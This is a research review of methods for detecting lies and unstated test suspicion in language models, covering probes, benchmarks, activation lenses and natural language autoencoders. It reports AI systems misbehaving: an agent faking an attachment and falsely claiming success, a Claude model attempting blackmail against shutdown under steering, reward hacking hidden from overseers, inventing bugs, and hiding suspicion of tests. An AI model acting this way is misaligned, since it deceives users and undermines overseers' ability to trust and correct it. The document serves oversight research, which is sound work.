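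Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This reply would count as dishonest under the benchmark, though it is doubtful that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone.

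A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK when told that it could stop role-playing. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying when it said so.

Labels taken from the chain of thought avoid some of these problems, but any deception that the model doesn't write out is labeled "honest". A test using these labels therefore can't show whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

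Labels can be unreliable even when researchers check a model's beliefs directly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some apparent cases of a model giving in to the user were probably random variation between answers.

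Models that act as well as talk offer firmer evidence. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents had seen and done. One agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The log shows that the report was false and that the agent had the information to know this, but not why the agent wrote it.

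### True and false denials in the same words

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses, written by four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most datasets when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A language model judging the transcripts did best overall.

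That judge failed on the hardest dataset, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials are true, while others are lies by a model that has answered the same question correctly elsewhere, and a lie can have the same wording as a true denial. One of the benchmark's probes had an AUC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at a middle layer ranked the answers well, but every lie scored below its cut-off.

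A high AUC on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and a rule that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge had an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

They also built a detector that needed no examples of lying. They took 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. The resulting direction separated true denials from identically worded false ones in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal knowledge that a reply denies. But the true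 and false denials followed different questions, so the detector may partly be responding to the questions.

The benchmark's labels have errors too. In another dataset, models choose wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the official answers, and it marked 13% as wrong in the examples labelled honest and 34% in the examples labelled as lies. Some of the supposed lies may therefore be correct answers to questions whose official answers are wrong.

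### One probe or several?

A single detector may never catch every lie if lies about different things leave different traces. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 versions of the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

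The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions where the model's assigned role pressures it to deny a fact it knows. On these questions, the standard probe scored 0.374, below chance, and a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

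The 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each best probe using the same data they scored it on. The differences between probes are partly real, though, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a test on artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance.

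Hopkins and colleagues also found that detectors did not transfer well between kinds of lie. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for others, and training on a wider mixture did not help. A detector trained on one type of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned surface features of particular lies, and that a model may have no access to the real reason for its answer, in which case asking "did you lie?" cannot reveal it.

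Specialised probes make the most sense when a developer knows which kind of deception to expect. An auditor looking for an unknown belief doesn't know which probe to trust, and running all of them produces more false alarms.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for three families of models, some of which had extra training to lie in different styles. EleutherAI, which took part, reports that the organisers' three activation probes averaged balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.56, with the Did-You-Lie probe at 0.502. EleutherAI's method, which used a small language model to check the claims in each transcript against its own knowledge, scored 0.832. A version with access to the suspect model's internals scored 0.890. This version prompted the suspect model to assess its own transcript and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used an activation probe only when an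 agent's transcript contained no checkable claims, so most of the improvement probably came from the yes/no probabilities. Fact-checking works for false trivia answers, but it cannot show whether a model secretly believes its user is a woman. EleutherAI also recommends combining several narrow probes.

### A weak hope and a strong one

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds only to something that often accompanies lying. The strong hope is that a detector will justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain hidden goal. A developer could then use that claim to help argue that the model is safe.

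Current detectors are far from meeting the strong hope. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. A detector that catches 31% of lies and has a 1% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe on trained lies. If the model denies having the goal and this detector doesn't flag the denial, the probability that the goal exists falls only to 41%. To bring it below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 95% of lies. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none caught as many as half of any model's lies. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any of their organisms to evade the detectors, which a model under pressure to conceal something might learn to do.

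There is better evidence that these methods can help investigators than that they detect beliefs. Activation tools helped Cywiński and colleagues' auditor guess secrets, and a detector with an AUC of 0.75 can help investigators decide which transcripts to read first. But a detector could do this by responding to an instruction to deceive, an unusual topic or the style of a denial, so its usefulness would not show that it detects beliefs.

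## Claude models that did not say they suspected a test

Developers test a model in invented situations to learn how it would behave in real ones. This works only if the model behaves the same way in both. In one test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. A model may decline to blackmail him because it objects to blackmail or because it noticed that the situation looks staged. The refusal reads the same in both cases, and the model may not mention what it noticed.

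Anthropic has looked for cases where its Claude models suspected a test but did not say so. Nobody deliberately trained the models to hide this suspicion, so researchers can't check their readings against a planted belief, as they could with model organisms.

### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes safety tests of the model, some of which used interpretability tools. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read the emails in a blackmail test. The researchers used steering to suppress such features. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that some of the steering vectors came from sparse autoencoder features and others from pairs of prompts, such as one that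 called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. Under steering, the model said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

These results suggest that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But a feature for "AI safety" may also represent the model's concern for safety, so suppressing it could weaken a reason for refusing that is unrelated to tests.

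In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment with more narrowly chosen directions. They found these with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as though the remaining layers would leave it unchanged, whereas the Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers usually do to it, using the matrix

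J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>.

Each entry of J<sub>ℓ</sub> is the effect of a small change in one coordinate of the activation at layer ℓ and token t on one coordinate of the final activation at the same or a later token t′, averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Applying the output layer to J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub> ranks the words that the activation would typically make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The list can include words that the model never says in that run.

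Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything in the blackmail test, the lens ranked "leverage" highly at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" highly at the shutdown announcement. It also ranked "fake" and "fictional" highly early in the prompt. The researchers erased the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to fakery or testing, including "simulation", "mock" and "testing". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the erasure.

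| | Ordinary runs | Directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The drop in stated suspicion is weak evidence about belief. The lens picks out directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so erasing the direction for "fictional" should make the model less likely to call the scenario fictional, whatever it believes. The blackmail attempts are more informative because they don't depend on those words. If the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the erased group by chance about once in 10,000 times.

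The model may also have suspected a test in some of the ordinary runs without saying so. In about 52 ordinary runs, it didn't say it was in a test, yet it attempted blackmail in none of them. At the rate found after erasure, about four of those runs would have included an attempt, and the chance of none is about 2%.

Alternatively, the erasure may have removed more than suspicion. The lens also ranked "fake" highly when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. If the "fake" direction represents fakery in general, including the model's own, erasing it might also make the model less sensitive to dishonesty. A comparison with ordinary runs also cannot show how much of the effect came from merely disturbing the model. Measuring this would require erasing 28 unrelated directions.

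After the erasure, the model still refused to blackmail in 93% of runs, usually on the grounds that it was wrong. Zvi had already argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, based on the 2025 results, that suspicion of being tested was not the main reason for the model's better safety scores, because the model also improved on tests it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning by broadcasting it to many separate processes. The researchers argue that the directions found by the lens play a similar role. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activations, and the model reported it 54% of the time. They then disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relay lens directions between tokens, and the rate fell to 9%. Disabling random heads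 in the same layers did not lower the rate. In an outside commentary, Neel Nanda reported an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later improved the lens by discarding activations that mainly added noise to the average.

### Turning an activation into sentences

A list of single words doesn't show what the model takes to be fake. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in full sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

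1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
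4. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, in which more accurate reconstructions earn higher rewards.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 and guessing the average gives an error of 1, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

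A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions are readable largely because both copies first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. For each summary, Opus was asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the text. Without this training, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing the final descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that they rely on ordinary meaning and not a private code.

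#### Fluent but wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

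The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it fits the text's theme, as when a description of a text about Korean historical records names a source that the text doesn't mention. These checks also cover only claims about the text, so they can't verify a claim that the model suspects a test.

### Findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

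Some descriptions led to predictions that researchers could check elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions often mentioned the language of the eventual reply and almost never any other foreign language.

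The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is good corroboration because the search could have found none and did not require interpreting activations.

In another case, the model had to use a code tool to solve a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed the one for 92.

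It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. In what appears to be the same test, the Jacobian lens ranked "hiding" highly before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" just afterwards. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, which could explain both words even if the model did not intend to deceive.

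An experiment on rewards came closer to testing a belief. A system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation from the system prompt. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

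As in Herrmann and Levinstein's record player example, the intervention targets information the model acts on rather than the answer. Odd numbers do not appear in the edit, so it is unlikely to work just by making the model favor the words it contains. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

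### Counting transcripts with unstated suspicion

To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from every transcript. An automated grader flagged a transcript if at least one description referred to a test. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

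These rates are sensitive to rare errors because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% would require only 0.6% of them to mention a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, but under the same assumption, a false-alarm rate of 3% per description would flag 78% of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations is therefore better evidence that the grader works, though the grader could still make more mistakes on text that resembles a test.

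The method also missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail test, the model said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. If such a remark takes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But even descriptions of tokens next to these remarks didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens would not entirely solve the problem.

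The meaning of a flag is also unclear. The phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, but a model can recognise the style of a benchmark without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a student can recognise an exam question in a textbook. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and may have learned what GPQA questions look like, so it could supply the name when the activation represents only a difficult chemistry question with four options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond the activation, a risk that is much smaller with a linear probe.

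### Testing a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot directly verify whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the measured suspicion changed accordingly. All three comparisons broadly matched the predictions, but each result has another possible explanation.

- **Tests and real use.** They flagged more transcripts from many evaluations than from real use. This could reflect the format of the tasks. Of 50 real coding sessions, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that the topic alone can trigger a flag.
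- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measured suspicion stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were within noise. The rewriting removed the exam format as well as a reason to suspect a test.
- **Steering.** They calculated a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt. Adding it raised the measured suspicion on six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered it. But they applied the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may simply have described what they had added.

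A better comparison would separate the prompt's format from the model's belief about whether it is in a test. It could include benchmark questions pasted in by real users and tests built from recorded customer conversations. If the descriptions follow the format in both cases, they do not reflect whether the model thinks it is in a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the preceding transcript came from an evaluation, might also track suspicion. They prefer NLAs because the question could prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected before, and because a deceptive model might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would still be a useful baseline. Without one, it's hard to know how much of the measured suspicion can be detected only with access to activations.

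#### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers also tested both reading methods on models whose trained-in behavior they already knew. The NLA test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. From these, it had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with an NLA identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other interpretability tools.

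The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it might have recalled the invented study from its own training instead of getting it from the activation. But an NLA trained at a later layer, which also started as a copy, did not mention reward models, so the choice of activation mattered.

The Jacobian lens test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens ranked words such as "fake" and "secretly" highly on ordinary coding requests, while a clean baseline showed almost none of them. But the words were already prominent in a version trained only on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The words may therefore reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

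#### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between methods is most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model suspects a test, and a method flags 80% of transcripts in which the model suspects one and 20% of those in which it doesn't. A flag raises the probability to 80%. A flag from a second, equally good method raises it to 94% if the two methods make errors independently. If both methods flag the same transcripts because they respond to the exam format, the probability stays at 80%.

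The methods used on Claude are only partly independent. NLAs, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders all read the residual stream. Claude models also wrote the summaries used to train the NLAs, and rewrote the prompts to make them more realistic. Agreement between an NLA and a sparse autoencoder is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an NLA and a search of the training data, or between one of these methods' readings and a change in behaviour.

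The evidence that suspecting a test affects behaviour and the evidence that the suspicion goes unreported come mostly from different models. Erasing the directions changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but the model had stated its suspicion in 71% of ordinary runs. In Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggest suspicion where the model never stated it, but the comparisons measured how suspicion changed, not whether it made the model behave better. Researchers would need both kinds of evidence from the same runs to establish an unreported belief under the working definition. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

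### When models write down less of their reasoning

In a passage that Willison quotes from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic explains why it left out full results for blackmail and two similar scenarios. The model had often said that it suspected a test. Because the prompts were all variants of three situations, Anthropic expected that the model also suspected a test in the runs where it did not say so. Anthropic could not observe this unstated suspicion directly and inferred it only from the model's text, which required the model to voice its suspicion at least some of the time.

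Models' written reasoning may reveal less as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to understand models fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is therefore working on monitors that read activations.

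NLAs take too much compute for most of this monitoring because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes take far less compute, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. An auditor could use NLAs on a few transcripts to form a hypothesis, then train a probe to check it on many more.

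Lindsey also notes that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These incidents include cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.
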